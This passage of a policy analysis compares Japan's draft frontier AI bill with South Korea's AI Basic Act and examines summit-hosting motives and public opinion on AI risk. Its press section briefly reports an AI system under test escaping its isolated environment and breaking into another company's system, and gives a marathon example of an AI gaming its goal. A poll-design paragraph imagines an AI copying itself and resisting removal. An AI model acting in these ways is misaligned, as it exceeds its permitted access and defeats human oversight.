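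South Korea had less need to start from scratch because it had already passed a law, though the summer bills show that some lawmakers considered that law insufficient. In the autumn, the Japanese government was preparing new duties while South Korea's were still in their grace period.

### The Japanese draft and Article 32 compared

| | Japan's outline, November 2026 | South Korea's Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
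| Status | Outline of a bill | In force since January 2026 |
| Who has the duty | Providers of highly capable AI services | Developers of high-performance AI |
| How the law selects models | By capability, with the level undecided | 10^26 FLOP and two further criteria |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and unexpected behaviour | Harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights |
| Safety duty | Safeguards against the specified risks | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
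| Regular reports | None in the outline | Results go to the science minister |
| Incidents | Report serious harm, with no deadline yet | Monitor and respond, with draft reporting deadlines |
| Enforcement | Recommendation, order, then penalty | Order, then fine |
| Maximum penalty | Undecided | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Foreign companies | Covered if use in Japan is high enough | Covered if they affect South Korean users or the market |

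The Japanese outline focuses more closely than South Korea's law on the harms ministers described in Seoul. A company could meet much of the Korean duty by writing about discrimination and privacy, but a Japanese rule would require it to address weapons, cyberattacks and AI that oversteps its limits. Japan could also cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If officials set the capability threshold too high, however, the new law could cover no models at first, as the South Korean government believed of its own law.

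Both countries would have to issue an order before punishing a company for poor safety work. Japan would issue a recommendation before the order, which would give companies another chance to fix the problem but also give uncooperative ones more time before punishment. However, Japan could punish a failure to report without first ordering better safeguards. If Faisal's figure is right, Japan's largest fine would be about 30 times South Korea's, though a large developer could still afford it.

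South Korea's duty is broader in one important respect. A covered developer must examine risks from the start of development and send the results to the ministry, even if nothing has gone wrong. The proposal that Tonomura and Okada helped write in 2024 also included regular reports to the government. The Japanese outline instead relies on reports of serious harm and on officials knowing when to ask. If a provider's own tests showed that a model could help make a pathogen, and nobody outside the company knew, the outline has no regular report that would require the provider to tell officials.

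## Whether hosting summits showed conviction or a search for status

Besides making rules at home, both governments have brought other countries together to talk about AI. Japan put the subject on the agenda when it chaired the G7 in 2023, South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in 2024, and Prime Minister Takaichi wants a summit in Japan soon. A host gains attention and prestige whatever the meeting is about, so hosting is not clear evidence that a government cares about frontier risk, even though it takes more work than signing a declaration.

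### The argument from status

Scholars usually make this argument about "middle powers". According to *South Korea's mismatched diplomacy in Asia*, the term first meant countries of middling wealth, military spending, population and territory, and later also came to imply a certain style of foreign policy. Cooper (2021) writes that such countries had long been shut out of global summits. That changed when leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies began to meet during the 2008 financial crisis, and middle powers could host summits and propose policies.

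Before the 2024 Seoul summit, South Korea had hosted the G20 in 2010, a forum on foreign aid in 2011 and the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012. Snyder, Bradford and colleagues call this "hosting diplomacy" in *Middle-Power Korea* and credit it with raising the country's profile. CSIS's *The Korean Pivot* describes the benefit as "nodal power", the influence a country gains by being the hub where others meet. Finance, aid, nuclear security and AI have little in common, which suggests that hosting itself was part of the attraction.

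Hosting is also a fairly safe way to seek influence. Pearls and Irritations' *South Korea's middle power diplomacy faces a harder test* points out that South Korea depends on the United States for its security and sells it about one-sixth of its exports. The South Korean government therefore has good reason to avoid a quarrel over American AI companies, but it can invite them to a summit without offending anyone.

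The argument fits Japan less well, because Japan belongs to the G7 and hosts its summit every seven years, so it doesn't need a meeting on AI to be included in talks among major powers. Juliet Lee, writing for the Asia Society, does count Japan, though, among the Asian middle powers that sought a larger role at a G20 summit the United States boycotted.

### The argument from concern or from rules

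A government might instead host because it fears what AI could do, or because it wants a say in rules that others would otherwise write. These motives can lead to different policies. A country that imports most of its AI may want light, common international rules without believing AI could cause a catastrophe.

Host countries have sometimes changed what an institution does. *Middle Power Leadership and the Evolution of the G20* (2021) argues that leadership by countries such as Canada, Australia and South Korea was a main force behind the G20's rise. South Korea also put development on the G20's agenda, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Governance and Middle Powers* reports that this became one of the few priorities with unanimous support. So a country that hosts partly for prestige can still have a lasting effect on the institution.

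Each motive predicts a somewhat different record.

| | Status | Concern about severe harm | Influence over rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort over time | Peaks at the event | Continues while the danger does | Continues between events |
| International texts | Broad enough for everyone to sign | Name severe harms and ask for tests or limits | Resemble the host's own approach |
| At home afterwards | Little money or law | Testers, budgets and duties on developers | Rules that match the international text, whether strict or light |

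### Why Japan took up AI in 2023

Japan's turn to chair the G7 came in 2023, so its choice of AI as a subject is better evidence of its motives than its hosting.

Enthusiasm for AI was high in Tokyo that spring. Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, counted at least six cabinet ministers who had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT, including Takaichi, then science minister. On 9 May an AI expert surprised Prime Minister Kishida by speaking to him in an imitation of Kishida's voice. Two days later, Kishida told the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council that AI could raise productivity at a time of labour shortages but also carried risks such as deepfakes and privacy leaks. On 15 May he said he wanted to start a "Hiroshima AI Process".

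One government source told the Asahi Shimbun newspaper that Japan was a tortoise overtaking the hares because regulation had made them stop to rest. An official who saw other countries' rules as a chance for Japan to catch up was probably not very worried about catastrophe, but a single anonymous remark is poor evidence of what the whole government thought.

The council's reasons were similar to Kishida's. Its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, written after the G7 summit, said Japan should lead the discussion of international rules because AI has no borders. It also called for a bold strategy "so as not to fall behind". Its seven examples of risk included crime and more sophisticated cyberattacks, but not weapons or loss of control. The council did promise to look for risks that might arise later.

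Kishida was open about wanting to lead. In October 2023 he told an internet governance forum, "We will lead the creation of international rules," according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). He made a similar pledge in May 2024 when he announced the Hiroshima Friends Group. KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024) noted that Hiroshima was his home constituency, which gave him a personal reason to attach its name to a success. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* found the new framework short on detail and focused on disinformation, as one would expect if he was seeking status.

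Japan's effort did not peak at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, although the status explanation predicts that it would. The G7 finished the main texts seven months later, and Japan kept recruiting supporters after its presidency ended. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, stressed how quickly the G7 had agreed on a framework that could serve as a common foundation.

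Japan's interest in AI rules also predates ChatGPT. In a message to the Friends Group, Takaichi recalled that as communications minister in 2016 she had used Japan's G7 presidency that year to propose talks on principles for developing AI (*The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). She naturally presents her record favourably, but few voters would have noticed such a proposal at the time.

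A wish to influence the rules therefore best explains what Japan did in 2023. It also fits the light-touch law Japan passed in 2025, which relied on voluntary guidelines much as the Hiroshima process did. Concern about severe harm played some part in the process, since the code of conduct covers weapons and models that copy themselves, but Kishida and his advisers did not give those dangers as their reason for starting it.

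### How South Korea came to co-host in 2024

South Korea agreed to host before discussions began at the first summit. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, announced the next two hosts in her opening remarks at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, according to Reuters' *South Korea and France to host next two AI Safety Summits*. The discussions at Bletchley therefore can't have persuaded South Korea to host, although its officials may already have been worried about frontier AI.

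President Yoon's remarks to the Bletchley summit suggest that he had in mind dangers other than the severe harms described in the Bletchley Declaration. He warned that the digital gap was widening the economic gap and that disinformation could undermine freedom and elections, according to Daum's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit*. These concerns were real, and he repeated them in Seoul six months later.

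When South Korea's presidential office announced the summit at home in April 2024, it already listed innovation and inclusion beside safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*. CADE's *South Korea to host second global AI safety summit* reported that the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, expressed both concern and pride in one sentence, calling Bletchley a milestone in dealing with AI's potential risks and saying he was pleased that his country "takes the baton from the UK".

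The most specific aim appeared in Yoon's joint article with Rishi Sunak. Daum reported that they called for global standards and promised to ask companies to do more to show how they assessed and responded to risk. This went well beyond wanting a successful meeting. But Britain had started the summit series, and the joint article doesn't show which government wanted which parts.

Yoon's ambitions for AI went beyond the summit. On 26 September 2024 he inaugurated a presidential committee on AI to help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The committee discussed a national strategy and private investment in AI. Hosting a summit with the leading AI companies is clearly useful to a country that wants to be in the top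 three.

Events after the summit only partly support the status argument. The AI Basic Act's frontier duty goes further than one would expect from a host seeking status, although lawmakers had begun work on an AI law before the summit. The expectation that such a host would spend little holds up better, since the safety institute has six technical evaluators.

### South Korea at the United Nations and APEC in 2025

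South Korea's AI diplomacy continued after Yoon lost office. In September 2025, when the country held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council, Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate on AI and international peace and security.

The presidency of the UN Security Council passes to a different member each month, so South Korea did not have to campaign for it. But the country in the chair can choose the subject of a special debate, and South Korea chose AI when it could have chosen a subject closer to home, such as North Korea. This is modest evidence that it took the security risks of AI seriously. The debate also gave a new president a prominent stage, and chairing it did not commit his government to any testing or regulation.

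South Korea then hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju from 31 October to 1 November 2025, with AI among the subjects. The London think tank Chatham House saw the event as a sign of the country's continuing ambition to become a global power, though it was describing the whole meeting rather than its work on AI. The absence of agreed limits on dangerous models is weak evidence of what South Korea wanted, because APEC exists to promote trade and growth and its members' commitments are voluntary, which made such an agreement unlikely.

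Lee also promoted the country's AI ambitions without hosting a summit. In July 2026 he travelled to San Francisco and addressed business leaders from around the world. His *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with praise for the city's innovators and presents South Korea's "vision for a new era of artificial intelligence". Investors and executives would expect a speech about opportunity, but Lee's choice to address them also shows what he wanted from the trip.

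Yoon and Lee came from rival parties, but both sought a leading international role on AI, so one president's vanity can't explain the policy. It could reflect a lasting interest in AI rules, or a habit of hosting summits that South Korean governments had formed long before either man took office.

### Takaichi's plan for a summit in Japan

Takaichi ordered preparations for a summit on AI's risks and other issues on 19 December 2025, more than three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. "AI will dictate our national power," she told her ministers that day, and she called on government and business to "launch a counteroffensive", Jiji Press reported. She also promised more than ¥1 trillion for AI, over 100 times the safety institute's ¥8.8 billion.

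Her party connected the summit to safety more directly. In an emergency proposal issued the same day, an LDP committee urged Japan to build an international safety and security network around its institute, include developing countries in it, and host a summit early. The aim was to spread Japan's "trustworthy AI" around the world. The proposal combined a serious plan for testing frontier models with a hope that safety would help sell a Japanese brand of AI.

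Takaichi became more specific about the dangers after Mythos. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026, she spoke of the "serious risks" posed by frontier AI and the need to protect finance, telecommunications and electricity from cyberattacks. According to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026), she also said Japan would build on its manufacturing experience and work with other countries and technology companies with the aim of hosting a summit.

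On 10 July Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, to arrange the summit with other countries quickly. According to the text published by the Prime Minister's Office, she promised in the same speech to strengthen the safety institute and review the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate advanced models. By the Paris talks in November, she was naming loss of control as a risk as well as cyberattacks. She said there that Japan hoped to advance international cooperation under an "evolved free and open Indo-Pacific", according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. The phrase refers to Japan's main foreign policy strategy for the region, so she also had diplomatic reasons for the summit.

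Takaichi wanted a summit before she gave frontier risk as a prominent reason for it, so fear of models like Mythos is unlikely to have been behind the original plan. But a search for status does not predict that her government would begin drafting binding duties before it had announced a date for the summit, when it had no event to prepare for and no foreign audience to impress.

Japan's national ambition remained just as strong. On 25 November the government presented plans to declare its aim of making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the goal will go into Japan's revised national security documents, along with plans to rely less on foreign AI and to acquire technology that makes Japan indispensable to others. On 27 November, officials outlined the bill with penalties for AI providers.

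### When both motives are at work

Officials can want prestige and fear a danger at the same time, and one motive can strengthen the other. Yoon promised a safety institute in front of other leaders at his own summit, so failing to open it would have embarrassed him. A minister who cared only about safety might have welcomed the summit because it gave colleagues who cared only about prestige a reason to fund an institute.

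The search for status can also weaken a summit's agreement, because a host that wants a long list of signatories will be tempted to drop any clause that a large country dislikes. Snyder warns that a country with limited resources has to put them where it has expertise to keep making a difference. South Korea could host an AI summit with its existing diplomats, but it needed specialists to test models, and it hired few.

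Much of the evidence fits either motive. Kishida may have promised to "lead" because he wanted credit or because he feared that bad rules would harm Japan. A declaration may be broad because the host wanted praise or simply because dozens of governments had to agree on it. Even a burst of work before a summit is ambiguous, since people who care about a problem also use deadlines to get things done.

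Choices that attract little attention abroad are better evidence of motive. South Korea's science ministry shortened the proposed deadline for reporting AI incidents in a technical guideline, which suggests conviction because the change was unlikely to win the country any prestige. The small number of evaluators, which was just as obscure until a lawmaker asked about it, suggests less conviction.

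A summit in Japan would be a better test of the country's conviction than any speech so far. As host, Takaichi's government could put the unfinished work on shared risk thresholds back on the agenda and ask guests to adopt incident reporting like that in its own bill. If the United States objected, Japan would have to choose between keeping the stronger text and getting more countries to sign.

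## Public opinion and press coverage of catastrophic AI risk

There is little sign that voters or journalists pushed the two governments into acting on frontier AI. Polls in 2025 and 2026 found people in Japan worried about false information and data breaches, and many South Koreans worried about their jobs. The pollsters did not ask either public whether AI might cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Most of the results also came out after the government decisions they might have explained.

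### Surveys that cover both countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, an average of about 1,200 per country. It surveyed people in Japan and South Korea by phone. One question was whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

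In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, among the lowest shares. The median across the countries was 34%, and the US share was about half. The largest group in both South Korea and Japan was equally concerned and excited, at 61% and 55% respectively, according to New Space Economy's summary of the survey, *What does the world think about artificial intelligence* (2025).

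Few South Koreans were mainly worried about AI, but 77% were at least as concerned as they were excited. The result can sound reassuring or alarming depending on how the answers are grouped. Neither figure shows what respondents had in mind, since someone worried about a child's homework would have given the same answer as someone worried about a pathogen.

In a survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026), 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, compared with 83% in China and 36% in Australia. Ipsos set Japan apart from both the enthusiastic Asian countries and the more nervous Australia and New Zealand. The survey measured excitement and nervousness separately, so South Koreans' excitement does not mean they see no danger. In India, for example, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous.

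A third study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), allows some comparison over time. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries, including Japan and South Korea, in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They questioned different people each time, so changes in the results show a general trend, not how many individuals changed their minds. Both surveys predate Claude Mythos, so neither can show whether it alarmed the public.

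In a survey that the Japanese government's study group cited, 77% of respondents wanted AI regulated, though they may have been thinking of privacy or deepfakes rather than frontier models. But the 2025 Act would probably have been stricter if public demand had been driving policy.

### What people worried about in 2026

A poll by the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper found that 91% of people in Japan feared manipulation by false information made with AI, according to *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI-generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026). The poll concerned a risk that people can already see on their phones.

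*Has Your Parent Met with "AI Fraud"?* (KK Kyodo News, 2026) reports a survey of people in their thirties to fifties with parents aged 65 or over. About one in five said a parent had encountered fraud or other trouble related to AI. Even so, 51.4% of all respondents wanted their parents to use generative AI.

The poll closest to the frontier-risk agenda was about cyberattacks. Jiji Press interviewers approached 2,000 adults across Japan from 13 to 16 November 2026, and 57.1%, or about 1,140, gave valid answers. According to *76 Pct of Japanese Back Greater Govt Role in Cybersecurity* (2026), 76.9% thought the government should be more involved in companies' efforts to stop cyberattacks from exposing personal information, while 9.5% disagreed and 13.6% had no clear opinion.

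The sampling error is only about two or three percentage points, although people who did not answer may have held different views. The question's wording is a bigger limitation. Jiji linked the rise in data breaches to AI, but its question was about protecting customers' data, so a respondent could want the government to inspect a shop's security without having an opinion on whether it should regulate OpenAI.

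Two-thirds of the online adults surveyed in South Korea felt that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). This is compatible with the high excitement that Ipsos found, because workers can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear that employers will replace them with one.

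Rules for frontier AI would do little about most of these worries.

| Worry | Where | Would the frontier rules address it? |
|---|---|---|
| False information made with AI | Japan | No, the November 2026 outline leaves it to existing laws and guidelines |
| Fraud using AI | Japan | No, for the same reason |
| Data breaches caused by cyberattacks | Japan | Partly, by making providers stop models from helping attackers |
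| Losing a job to AI | South Korea | No |

Officials in Tokyo left false information out of their bill, though it would have been an obvious place to start if they had wanted to satisfy the voters in these polls. They included biological weapons, which none of the polls mentioned. South Korea's labelling rules for deepfakes address a more everyday worry, but the frontier AI duty in Article 32 does not.

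### Worry about catastrophe

A pollster who wants to know whether people believe in catastrophic AI risk has to ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, ideally over a stated period. People can dislike AI without expecting it to kill anyone, and they can be concerned about a catastrophe while thinking it very unlikely, as many airline passengers are about a crash.

American polls have measured concern about catastrophic AI risk more directly than the surveys of Japan and South Korea described above. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself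 threatening humans. That distinction between misuse and loss of control would be just as useful in a Japanese or Korean poll.

One South Korean survey asked about control of AI, but it polled managers rather than the public. The newspaper Electronic Times surveyed 143 people who manage AI at companies and institutions. *"Not Yet… AI Can't Catch Up with Humans"* (Kwon, 2026) reported that 101 of them (70.6%) thought humans could control AI, while 42 did not.

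Almost three in ten of the surveyed managers responsible for AI doubted that humans could control it, but "control" can mean several things. One participant warned that people who trust AI blindly could be led into errors and bad decisions. Such overreliance can happen even when a system does exactly what its operators ask. The survey is also weak evidence of how ordinary voters feel, since these managers know more about AI than most people and many have a professional interest in believing that it can be managed.

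The same managers saw leaks of personal data and company technology as the most imminent threat, according to *Threats Named by AI Experts* (Jeong Da-eun, 2026). Most expected better technology and rules to solve the problem. They were worried enough to want guidelines, but their main concern was again an ordinary business risk.

### Comparing answers across languages

Japan and South Korea differ by only six points on Pew's middle answer, and translation can cause a difference that small. "Excited" is hard to render exactly in Korean. South Korean newspapers reporting on an American AI poll that September contrasted worry with *gidae*, which means hopeful expectation. A person could have hopeful expectations of a new medicine without being excited about it.

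People in one country may also be more inclined to pick a middle option, in which case more of them will say they are equally concerned and excited, even if their views are the same as their neighbours'. The method of contact can also affect results. S&P Global surveyed only internet users, while Pew phoned people in both countries and Jiji interviewed them. The surveys are better evidence of a large contrast, such as the one between 16% in South Korea and about half in the United States, than of how Japan and South Korea rank against each other.

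Translators would have to be especially careful with a question about losing control of AI, because a respondent might take "control" to mean government regulation, a parent's limits on a child's phone or the ability to switch off a machine. A pollster could avoid some of this confusion by describing a specific event, such as an AI system copying itself to another company's computers and resisting attempts to remove it.

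### What the press covered

The Japanese press covered everyday harms from AI. In early October 2026, the Japan Fact-check Center's *Online Fraud Using Generative AI* (2026) highlighted a report in the business newspaper Nikkei about a new kind of fraud. Criminals copy a real website and get AI systems to refer to the copy, so a chatbot could send a customer to the fake shop. The center was publishing more warnings because such fraud was spreading. Its job is to look for deception, so its choice of subject does not show what the press as a whole covered.

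Loss of control also received some attention. On 14 October, News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, perhaps with less and less human involvement. It also described a July incident in which an OpenAI system under test reportedly left its isolated environment, found a security flaw and broke into another company's system without being told to.

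Yoichi Onishi, who works on media technology at the Japanese broadcaster TBS, used a marathon to explain how an AI system could cause harm while pursuing the goal it was given. Someone told to finish first would train harder, but an AI system given the same goal might take a taxi for part of the route.

Much of this coverage was about events and warnings abroad. In September, Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that AI companies, including Anthropic, had told the UN Security Council about risks to humanity. Japan Today and News On Japan both publish in English, so their articles are poor evidence of what most Japanese voters read.

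South Korean newspapers also reported on concern about AI from abroad. Kwon introduced the managers' survey with a warning about the "end of humanity" from a researcher who had left Anthropic. Several days later, Kim Hyo-jin (2026), in *Nine in Ten Americans More Worried Than Hopeful About AI*, reported a CNN poll of 1,206 Americans, taken on 16 and 17 September, in which 88% were worried that AI might one day surpass human intelligence. Im (2026) covered the same poll for the newspaper Segye Ilbo under a headline beginning "AI Is Scary". A reader who saw only the headline might think it described South Koreans, who had expressed much less worry when Pew surveyed them.

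The South Korean press also applied some domestic pressure. In the autumn, for example, Edaily published reports criticizing the safety institute's shortage of evaluators, a real weakness in frontier policy, though lawmakers had supplied the figures.

These articles cannot show which risks dominated coverage or whether stories about loss of control became more common in 2026. An increase is likely because there was more to report. To measure it, researchers would need to choose several national newspapers and broadcasters, collect all their AI stories from before and after April 2026, and have at least two people sort them by risk using the same written definitions. They would need to report each risk's share of AI stories as well as the number, because a general increase in AI news could otherwise look like growing concern about catastrophe.

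### Who asked for what

In Japan, the demand for a frontier AI law came mostly from specialists, such as the lawyers who drafted one in 2024 and later joined the official working group. When that group heard from companies in November 2026, the strongest published call for binding rules came from Anthropic, an American developer, rather than from a Japanese rights group or alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend.

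South Korea gave civil society a more formal role by including it in the science ministry's working group on the AI Basic Act. Rights groups wanted stronger penalties, which would also have helped enforce the duty on frontier AI, but the examples in Seungmin Helen Lee's account of the debate were everyday harms such as fraud.

South Korean businesses were better organised around their own interests, but few of them would fall under Article 32. Their success in delaying fines is therefore weak evidence of how the public or the industry viewed catastrophic risk.

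### Whether public demand explains the policies

The main decisions came before the poll results were published, which makes it hard to attribute them to public opinion. South Korea's National Assembly passed the frontier duty in December 2024, two weeks before Pew began its interviews. Japan's Cabinet approved its light-touch bill in February 2025, while Pew was still making calls. Takaichi ordered a review of that law in July 2026, three months before news of the Yomiuri poll. Officials presented their draft of binding duties two days before Jiji's interviewers began asking about data breaches, and Japan's main package of cyber defences was by then six months old.

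Public pressure may still have played a role. Politicians hear from voters in other ways, and concern usually exists before anyone measures it. For example, public anger about deepfakes and copyright may have made it easier for the Japanese ruling party's panel to suggest penalties in June 2026. Officials then applied penalties to different harms in the November outline.

The United States gives another reason to doubt that public worry leads directly to regulation. Americans were far more anxious about AI than South Koreans in Pew's survey, and Kim Hyo-jin reported that 71% of Americans thought their federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Yet South Korea imposes a national duty on frontier developers, while the US government revoked its reporting rule in January 2025.

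Public opinion probably allowed both governments to act on frontier AI without forcing them to. Few Japanese voters would object to rules against AI that helps hackers, and more than three-quarters wanted the state to do more about data breaches. In South Korea, public enthusiasm for AI is consistent with the government's heavy spending on domestic models, and so few people were mainly worried about AI that ministers had little electoral reason to hire more safety testers.
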